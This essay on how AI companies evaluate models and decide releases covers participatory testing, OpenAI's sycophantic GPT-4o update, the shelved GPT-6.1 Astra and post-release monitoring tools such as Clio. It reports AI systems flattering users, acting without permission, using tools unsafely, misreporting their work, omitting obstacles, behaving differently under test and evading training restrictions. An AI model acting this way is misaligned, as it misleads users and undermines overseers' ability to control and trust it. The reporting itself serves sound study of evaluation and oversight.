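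The participants judged whether replies broke rules that Google had written. In the exercise, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men, a pattern that separate tests for race and gender would have missed. The paper reports no resulting change to the model. An ethics committee approved the study, and the company's own researchers analysed the results. The exercise covered only English, and the researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as planned.

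### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI has assembled a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 of them contributed to the October 2025 update on distress and emotional reliance. They wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies, rated their safety, or advised on the general approach.

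Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance, and 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide. These are relative reductions, and OpenAI does not give the rates behind them, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%.

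OpenAI's grading software produced more favorable results. On the mental health test, it rated 92% of the new model's replies as compliant, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5, a reduction of 89% in noncompliant replies. The two results don't contradict each other, because the software and the clinicians compared the new model with different predecessors. But a reader who saw only the software's figure would probably expect clinicians to be more impressed than they were.

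Clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of the replies. How good this is depends on how often they called a reply undesirable, because that affects how much they would agree by chance. Two people who each call half the replies undesirable at random will agree 50% of the time, but if each calls only a fifth undesirable at random, they will agree 68% of the time. Weidinger and colleagues' judges scored 0.50 on a measure that corrects for this, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Experts and affected people can bring knowledge that engineers lack, but neither exercise produced a single agreed standard of harm.

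OpenAI chose which risks to focus on, and the clinicians it consulted endorsed the choice. OpenAI updated the model and added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. The added tests may matter more than the update because they will outlast any one model.

The check on the results was only partly independent. OpenAI recruited the clinicians and does not say whether those who wrote ideal replies also rated the model later. Someone who helped define a good reply may favor a model trained on that definition. OpenAI also mentions user research, but no role for people who had been through psychosis or a suicidal crisis, or for their families. They could have told OpenAI whether a clinically correct reply would have made them close the app.

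People the company did not choose can judge its products more harshly. In October 2026 a watchdog group found that some child protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This finding does not refute the clinicians' ratings, because it concerns a different product and came a year later.

### Public input to OpenAI's rules

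OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare the document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking.

OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not review. The model's ranking agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the written rules match people's views because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the language model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec.

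Researchers and a language model turned the participants' rankings and comments into proposed rule changes. Participants had no vote on the rules, and an internal review adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it says its interpretation may not match what they meant. It published the data, so outsiders can check the analysis, but not the internal discussion that decided the outcome. OpenAI lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback it is investing in, so a later round could include showing participants the final proposals.

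Participants also judged each reply on its own, which was a more basic problem. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which people ranked without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. An adult may reasonably prefer a chatbot that agrees to write an erotic story, but the company can learn little from this preference about what happens when it offers the feature to hundreds of millions of people, some of them children.

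### When the advisers objected

OpenAI's own advisers raised these concerns a few months later. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026, describes a dispute over "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. OpenAI had selected a council of advisers on well-being from fields such as psychology and cognitive neuroscience. In January, after OpenAI had told the council it was going ahead, the members unanimously opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it.

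At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction system was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system could have misclassified about 12 million of them.

In March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it was prioritizing other products, but at the time it still planned to release the feature eventually. The newspaper's sources also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems, so it is hard to tell whether the council made any difference. The account relies on unnamed sources and internal documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* adds that OpenAI had introduced the council only hours before its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan on X in October 2025. Advisers have little chance of shaping a decision that the chief executive has already announced.

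When a company overrules the unanimous view of experts it selected, it should at least explain why in writing, so that outsiders can tell whether it weighed the advice or ignored it. That doesn't mean the council should have had a veto. Its members were experts in well-being, not representatives of the adults who wanted the feature, and OpenAI had an argument for treating adults as able to choose.

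### A workable procedure

The company behind the hypothetical assistant could do better with modest effort. It should first write down what it is still willing to change and who will decide. If the launch date, the voice mode and the friendly personality are all fixed, it should tell participants that they are there to improve the wording of replies, so they can decide whether that is worth their time. If it wants advice on whether to offer a voice mode at all, it has to ask before engineers have spent six months building one.

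The question also has to be concrete. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues had brought members of the public together to discuss AI's benefits and harms in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw little use in it. People find it hard to say how a general-purpose model might affect them, but they will have much more to say about a specific use, such as an assistant that replies to people in distress.

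Whom a company should recruit depends on the problem it wants to find. If a problem affects a share *p* of some group, the chance that *n* randomly chosen members include at least one person who has had it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a problem that affects 2% of all users, 20 interviews have only a 33% chance of including someone affected. If the same problem affects 30% of users who care for a sick relative, eight interviews with carers have a 94% chance. The company should therefore recruit separately from the groups most likely to suffer the harm. It should also look for people who have stopped using the product, and contact crisis lines and patient organisations, because a list of current customers leaves out former users and non-users.

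Participants in the Google DeepMind exercise were paid for their time, at or above the local living wage, so they had no reason to rush. A bonus for each failure would push people towards the failures that are easiest to find. The company should also pay for preparation. If someone leaves a session early, it should still pay them in full, since a person who needs the money may otherwise keep reading material that is making them ill.

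Some of the material will be distressing, and matching can make this worse. It produces better judgements, but people who judge hate speech against their own group spend hours reading insults aimed at people like them. Weidinger and colleagues built rest breaks and chances to opt out into the task. For the assistant, people who have survived a suicidal crisis could help define what counts as a harmful reply by reading short summaries, while clinicians read the full conversations. Anyone who wants to read more should be able to, with support available during the session and afterwards.

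Confidentiality has to protect the participants as well as the company. The company should store names separately from transcripts. It should tell participants beforehand who will read the transcripts and when staff would have to share what they said with someone else, for instance if a participant were in immediate danger. It can reasonably ask participants to keep an unreleased feature secret until launch, but an agreement that stops them from criticising the product afterwards would silence the people who know most about its faults.

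The company also needs to decide how to handle disagreement between judges before it sees any results. A majority vote is a poor choice when a harm falls on a minority. If one of five judges is disabled and only she recognises that a reply is demeaning, the other four will outvote her. In the Google DeepMind exercise, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person from the same group or profession read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a separate verdict, and the researchers kept all three judgements.

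Reading the judges' explanations also helps to separate kinds of disagreement. Some judges interpreted the rules differently, for example on whether a fictional story could break them, and a company can fix this by rewriting the rule. Other disagreements reflect different experiences or values, which rewording won't resolve. The company still has to decide whether a reply is acceptable, but it should record how each group voted so that the managers who approve the launch can see whose objections they are overriding.

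Finally, the company should report back to participants, for example with a list of their main findings, what it did about each one, who decided and why. Before a new rule takes effect, some participants should confirm that it reflects what they meant. OpenAI could have asked 50 of its 1,000 participants to do this in a few days. Groves and colleagues found that companies see little benefit in publishing such work, partly because they may regard their methods as commercial secrets. But a company can publish what it decided without revealing how it ran the sessions.

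### Objections to participation

Some of this work can be done quickly, although managers will object that it takes too long. Google DeepMind collected its 8,360 conversations and the judgements on them within a month, using 3,236 hours of participants' time. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, that time would cost about $65,000, not counting staff. Building trust with a patient organisation takes much longer. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that a company has to "invest before you need something from people". A standing panel would let the company ask questions at short notice, but the company would have to replace some members every year or so, because people who spend long enough with a product team begin to think like the team.

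Participants are also rarely representative. About a third of the people in OpenAI's exercise lived in the United States, which leaves an average of 37 for each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and this one was not random, since everyone had to be able to read English. The exercise therefore can't show what people in Kenya or Japan think. But a company needs a representative sample only to estimate how common a failure is. It can learn from a single carer that the assistant misreads a question about a child's medicine.

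The charge that participation is cosmetic is harder to answer. A reasonable test is whether participants have ever made a company give up something it wanted, and the cases above offer little evidence that they have. The clinicians helped OpenAI with an improvement it was already pursuing, OpenAI decided internally which public suggestions to accept, and the reasons for postponing adult mode were mixed. The clinicians may still have made ChatGPT safer, since they could improve its replies without having power over a launch. Without evidence of such power, though, the company should call their work consultation. Hiring psychiatrists also doesn't mean that a company has heard from their patients. Kallina and colleagues propose separate terms for consulting experts, developing a system with affected communities, involving the public, and public oversight, partly so that a company can't present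 one as another.

Some communities will not want to take part, and they may have good reasons. Groves and colleagues cite earlier research warning that participation can become unrecognised labour, and that a community can help build a product that later harms it. For instance, speakers of a minority language might refuse to help a company improve its speech recognition if they expect the police to use it against them. The company should accept the refusal instead of looking for one member who will say yes. It can still study complaints, published research and the work of independent organisations, and it should record any remaining questions as "not assessed". It may also have to keep the product out of some settings until it knows more, because the product can still harm people who decline to be studied.

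## From test results to a release decision

Suppose the evaluators run a new test of the hypothetical assistant, using 500 scripted conversations in which the characters only hint at distress. The assistant misses the hint in 30 of them, a failure rate of 6%, and the launch is nine days away. Whether this result affects the release decision depends largely on what the company decided before the test, above all what failure rate it would accept and who has to approve the launch.

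### Setting the threshold first

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its risk management process from international standards. In that process, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept at the planning stage, then compares its results with that limit after it has identified and analysed the risks. If the makers of the assistant have set no limit and have nine days to go, they will probably decide that 6% is acceptable.

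A threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose the company accepts a failure rate of at most 1%, and an improved version fails 3 conversations out of 500. The observed rate of 0.6% is below the limit, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1.5%, so the company hasn't shown that the product meets the limit. With 3 failures in 800 conversations, the upper bound would be just below 1%. The company should write down in advance whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound. Otherwise the product manager and the evaluator could reach different conclusions from the same result.

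Many companies avoid the question of how much harm is tolerable by requiring only that a new version do no worse than the current one. This is easier to agree on, but the new version can then share every fault of the old one. Small declines can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to be half a percentage point worse, because a difference that small could be noise, ten updates could make the system five points worse without any of them failing the test. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would expose this.

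False alarms also cause trouble, because managers who have seen several will tend to explain away the next warning. A company that runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get at least one in about 64% of harmless releases. It's better to agree beforehand to rerun any failed test on fresh prompts than to argue about the first result in the launch meeting.

The evaluators' report should go to a named person who is not responsible for meeting the launch date. The company also has to decide what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. If a launch goes ahead unless somebody objects, inconclusive evidence could let it proceed, because the evaluators have to show that the product is unsafe. The same evidence could delay a launch that needs someone's approval, because the product team then has to show that the product is safe enough.

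### Launch, fix, restrict, delay or cancel

The person who signs usually has more choices than yes and no. OpenAI has made each of these decisions since 2025.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The results meet the threshold and the remaining uncertainty is tolerable | The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI later called a mistake |
| Fix, then launch | The team knows the cause and can retest quickly | GPT-6.2, after early tests showed weaker resistance to attempts to bypass its rules |
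| Restrict | Most of the danger comes from one function or one group of users | The advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra |
| Delay | The company can get the missing evidence or safeguard | ChatGPT's "adult mode", though OpenAI's reasons were mixed |
| Cancel | The fault lies in the model and has no quick remedy | GPT-6.1 Astra |

Restricting a product preserves most of its benefits, but legitimate users may lose some useful functions. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said only a group of testers would initially get the model's advanced cybersecurity functions. It tightened the default limits again for GPT-6.2 in November 2026 and acknowledged that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A restriction also works only if the company can tell users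 apart. The makers of the assistant could switch off its voice mode for people under 18, but OpenAI's experience with age prediction suggests that many teenagers would still have access to it.

Along with the evidence, the company should record the threshold as it stood before the test, the decision and who made it, any objections, and the findings that would lead it to withdraw the product. A system card is no substitute for this record because it rarely identifies who argued against the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does have a change log worth copying. A similar log for thresholds would show whether anyone had changed one after seeing the results.

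### Collingridge's dilemma

Early test results can lead to bigger changes in a system, but testers know less at that stage about the harms it could cause. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

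Before the company builds the assistant's voice mode, it can drop the idea in an afternoon, but its only evidence is interviews and experience with other products. Nine days before launch, it has a working product and test results, but it has spent six months on engineering and booked the advertising. A year later, the company could find out how the voice mode affects people who use it every night. By then some of them may depend on it, and taking it away could hurt them.

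The dilemma is less severe for software because a company can often restore an old version within a day. The company can also learn more before a full launch by running an A/B test, in which it gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest, who keep the old one. However, the comparison covers only what the company chooses to measure.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

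OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later on 2 May, goes through the review process step by step. The blogger Simon Willison had called the first account "relatively thin", but the second reminded him of a good report on a service outage (Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*).

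OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality, had generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress.

The A/B test looked good as well. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

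This result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which its A/B tests also count. A model that had learned in training to win approval through flattery would therefore do well in the A/B test because of that flattery.

None of the tests OpenAI required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already defined sycophancy in its Model Spec as something models should avoid, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

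Some expert testers noticed that something was wrong, but accounts differ on how much. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. But if Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, testers had identified the specific problem before the launch.

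OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. The company says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Put that way, launching was the default, and the testers needed strong evidence to prevent it. OpenAI could instead have asked whether it had any evidence that the update was not sycophantic. It had none, because it had no test for sycophancy.

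After the update was released, one user asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. The testers could have written 200 similarly bad plans, given them to both the old and new versions, and counted how often each version encouraged the user. This would have taken a day or two and given them a rough measurement to check their impression against.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this fast partly because users complained about the flattery in public and many people could recognise it from a single screenshot.

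OpenAI called the restored version's responses more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, released in March and known as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The March version shows that the previous version can be a poor standard for judging a new one, and that a company can quickly come to depend on a flawed version.

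### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

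The promise about tests is the easiest to check. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included results on sycophancy, and in October the company added emotional reliance to its standard tests.

OpenAI's record on communication is mixed but improving. It published the results for its October 2025 update 24 days after the update. A year later it issued a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two smaller models, with sections on mental health, deception and other subjects. Outsiders can hardly check whether testers' impressions now carry more weight, since OpenAI weighs them in internal meetings. The best evidence that OpenAI will block a launch because of a model's behaviour is its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

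Commercial pressure continued. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This fits Collingridge's dilemma closely, though it doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise. By the time the company understood that some people had become attached to the chatbot, their attachment had made it harder to change.

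The lawsuits don't show whether OpenAI kept its promises. By November 2025 it faced five wrongful-death suits, but no court has yet tested their allegations. And in the best-known case, Adam Raine died in April 2025, before OpenAI made those promises.

### Less time and fewer human reviewers

The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the testing, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

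Both could be right, because automation speeds up prompt-based tests far more than it speeds up studies of real users. When the testing period shrinks, companies will probably cut the user studies first.

In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of product changes. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. The documents showed that Meta was considering automated reviews even for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, and that people would still examine new and complex issues.

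This has some merit, because the central team in the earlier example could evaluate only about seven of its company's 40 launches each quarter, and an automatic check of the rest would be better than none. But it is hard to decide which changes are low-risk, particularly if the answers come from a team that wants to launch. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Its staff might well have described the update as low-risk on a questionnaire, though the company concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch.

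A company that automates reviews can check the classification by having people re-examine a random sample of the changes marked "low-risk". If 2% of those changes are really dangerous, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Finding one would show that the questionnaire needs work, though it would not reveal the others.

### Knowing that something is wrong but not what to change

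Even a team that has time, a set threshold and a clear test failure may not know how to fix its product. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who develop products based on language models, including researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff. Their products included software that writes up clinical conversations and an educational platform that generates personalised maths stories. Teams collected evaluation data but often couldn't use it to improve their products, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval system or the model.

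Similarly, the hypothetical assistant's 6% failure rate doesn't show why it fails. The model may miss hints of distress, or it may detect them but follow an instruction to stay upbeat. Information from earlier conversations may interfere with its responses, or the distress filter may react only to explicit words. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

The team can change one part at a time and repeat the test. If it removes the instruction to stay upbeat and failures drop from 30 to 25 out of 500, the improvement may be real or just luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 5%, the team would need about 8,100 conversations with each version, or fewer if it tests both versions on the same conversations. The parts can also interact, and four parts that can each be switched on or off give 16 combinations to test.

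Reading the failed conversations is often quicker. If the assistant answered 22 of the 30 hints with a cheerful remark, the instructions are the first thing to examine. For the launch meeting, a report that groups the failures by likely cause is much more useful than a percentage, because managers can see whether the fix is probably a one-day change to the instructions or two months of retraining.

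Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal "vibe checks" are a sensible response to products whose output varies, and that companies should make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. The GPT-4o case supports this, since the informal check gave a better warning than the formal tests. But to know whether testers' impressions are reliable beyond this one case, a company would have to record them before each launch and compare them with what happened afterwards, including cases where testers felt uneasy and nothing went wrong.

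The interviews took place between February and May 2025. Most participants used other companies' models and had no dedicated evaluation staff. A company that trains its own model can investigate more deeply, but it faces the same problem. OpenAI's April update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial individually. A week after the launch, OpenAI could say only that each change may have contributed.

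### Who can stop a launch

Companies' safety policies are often vague about who makes the release decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed twelve AI companies' policies on catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build biological weapons. The researchers, who work or worked at the organisation SaferAI, scored each policy on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

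Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A policy that combined any company's best commitment on each criterion would score 54%. In governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, it would score 75% against a median of 20%, the widest gap of any area. That is encouraging in one respect, because a company can copy a competitor's rule about who decides without waiting for a scientific advance.

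Most of the companies qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most companies' policies showed no executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this point; Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each; and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which staff outside the project check whether colleagues followed the rules.

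These scores measure what companies have put in writing. A company may ignore a precise policy, or have a safety chief whom everyone obeys despite a vague one. The scoring also involved judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria. A policymaker who thinks aviation is the wrong model for AI could reasonably expect less from these companies. But outsiders can't tell afterwards whether a company followed its own rules unless they know who can stop a launch.

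The policies cover catastrophic risks, which companies have given the most formal attention. The assessment did not examine who can stop a product that makes users lonelier, but companies are unlikely to have settled that more clearly than who can stop a product that helps to make a weapon.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

Tests can still stop a major launch. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on reporting what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

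Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done. The model also improved by giving up less often when a task became difficult. The failures and the improvement may be connected, since a model trained to keep going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when the obstacle is a deliberate limit. A test that measured only completed tasks would have recorded this change as progress.

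Both this model and the April 2025 one had improved in ways that users would probably have liked, but this time the company gave more weight to the bad results. Deception was also one of the behaviours that OpenAI had promised to treat as a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI was also under pressure from events outside the tests. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 20 September another agent had got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Without this pressure, OpenAI might have released the same model despite the same test results.

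The decision also did not stop the company's other releases for long. OpenAI published a card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, nearly two months after the company had held back its predecessor (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers got an improved Astra two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October the earlier model would have come out. The decision was therefore less disruptive than the word "shelved" suggests, and it shows that a company can reject a model at a late stage without falling far behind.

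It is hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. GPT-6.2 Astra may have done better than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and still worse than GPT-6 Astra, the model on sale. Jain gave no figure for the standard in her published remarks, so outsiders can't compare the two decisions.

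OpenAI disclosed the problem and said it was investigating the cause. Infobae also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will look better than its behaviour in ordinary use, and a fixed threshold will become easier to pass as models get better at spotting tests.

All the reported failures of GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's own behaviour. Engineers could find them without studying users, by giving the model tasks and comparing its account of the work with the logs. The decision therefore shows that safety and alignment tests of a model's behaviour can stop a flagship release at OpenAI, but not that worrying findings from a study of users would do the same.

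## Learning from real use after release

Even a careful release decision can miss some harms, because a company can measure them only once people are using the product. Suppose the hypothetical assistant leads one user in 20,000 to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A pre-release study with 3,000 volunteers would have an 86% chance of including no such case, but the assistant's 10 million weekly users would include about 500.

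Other harms are common enough to find but appear too slowly to be caught before release. A two-month study can't show what happens to a user's friendships in the seventh month. Still others depend on local conditions. "See a doctor" is good advice where people can get an appointment within a day, but much less useful where the nearest clinic is a day's journey away.

Medicine has long had to learn about some harms after release. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* describes how VAERS, a US database of reported vaccine side effects, helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17.

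An AI company can learn from real use in four main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main bias | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A product the company can still withdraw, and a first group of users | A comparison between people with and without the product | Early users may be unusual, and slow harms won't show | Engineers, data scientists, someone who can stop the rollout |
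| Analysis of conversations | Stored conversations and written definitions of what to look for | Rates and descriptions of patterns | It covers what people type, not what they do afterwards | Data scientists, domain experts, privacy specialists |
| Randomised study of users | Consenting volunteers, questionnaires and several weeks | An estimate of how a design affects people | Volunteers follow a routine, and few are at high risk | Behavioural researchers, statisticians, an ethics board |
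| Field trial in an institution | A partner such as a clinic, and its records | The effect on the work and the people it serves | Willing partners get unusually good support | Local professionals, engineers, independent assessors |

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives the product to a small group, looks for problems and then decides whether to widen access. If the makers of the assistant started with 1% of their users, or 100,000 people, they could expect about five cases of the medicine problem, and the chance of having none would be below 1%. They would still need a way to detect those cases, because people who stop taking their tablets rarely report it to the company that made the software.

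The company should first release the product to a random 1% of users, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts who forgive mistakes and know how to work around them. Random selection also lets the company compare these users with everyone else. But this comparison misses effects that depend on many people having the product. For example, a full release could lead to many unnecessary calls to a crisis line, but 1% of users would make very few.

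OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions in stages, limiting them at first to selected testers, mainly to contain damage. It could learn little about ordinary use from those testers. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached everyone within two days, so OpenAI had almost no time to learn from the first users before the last ones received it.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

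During a rollout, the company needs to know how people use the product. Its staff can't read millions of conversations, and most users would object if staff tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool Anthropic built for this purpose.

Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation, leaving out private details. It groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see only the groups that remain. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

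Clio is also cheap enough for a company that can't afford a trial with hundreds of participants. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Analysts using Clio don't have to decide in advance what to look for, so they can find problems that nobody thought to test for. Clio once grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but investigators found that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and removed them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, then ran Clio and used the results to refine its safeguards.

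Clio has weaker privacy protections when Anthropic uses it for safety work than for research. To enforce its rules, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. A user who reads that the tool is privacy-preserving might not expect this, although Tamkin and colleagues disclose it. They also say that Anthropic doesn't punish accounts automatically based on Clio's groups.

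Even the research version may be less private than the audit suggests. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries of this kind. One concern is that the minimum group size counts accounts, and an attacker can open many.

The protections also hide many of the harms that monitoring is meant to find. Minimum group sizes remove rare cases, so Clio can miss a single example of extreme misuse. Limited data retention makes it hard to follow changes over months. Clio doesn't support analysis by geography, so it could easily miss a harm that arises only in one country's health system. A company therefore needs other methods to find rare, slow and local harms.

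### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's most ambitious published use of this approach is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the data came from the company's users. The study looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The paper calls this disempowerment.

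Researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation could be rated severe for the risk of false beliefs if Claude had confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

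About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

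The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045–0.052%). They had acted in a way that didn't fit their values in 0.018% (0.016–0.021%), for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't go back to tell the chatbot.

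The figures are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest, because the intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the models that rated the conversations. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error could mean rating a moderate case as severe. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases, roughly two-thirds of the number of severe cases it found. Screening also missed slightly more than a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't give precise rates.

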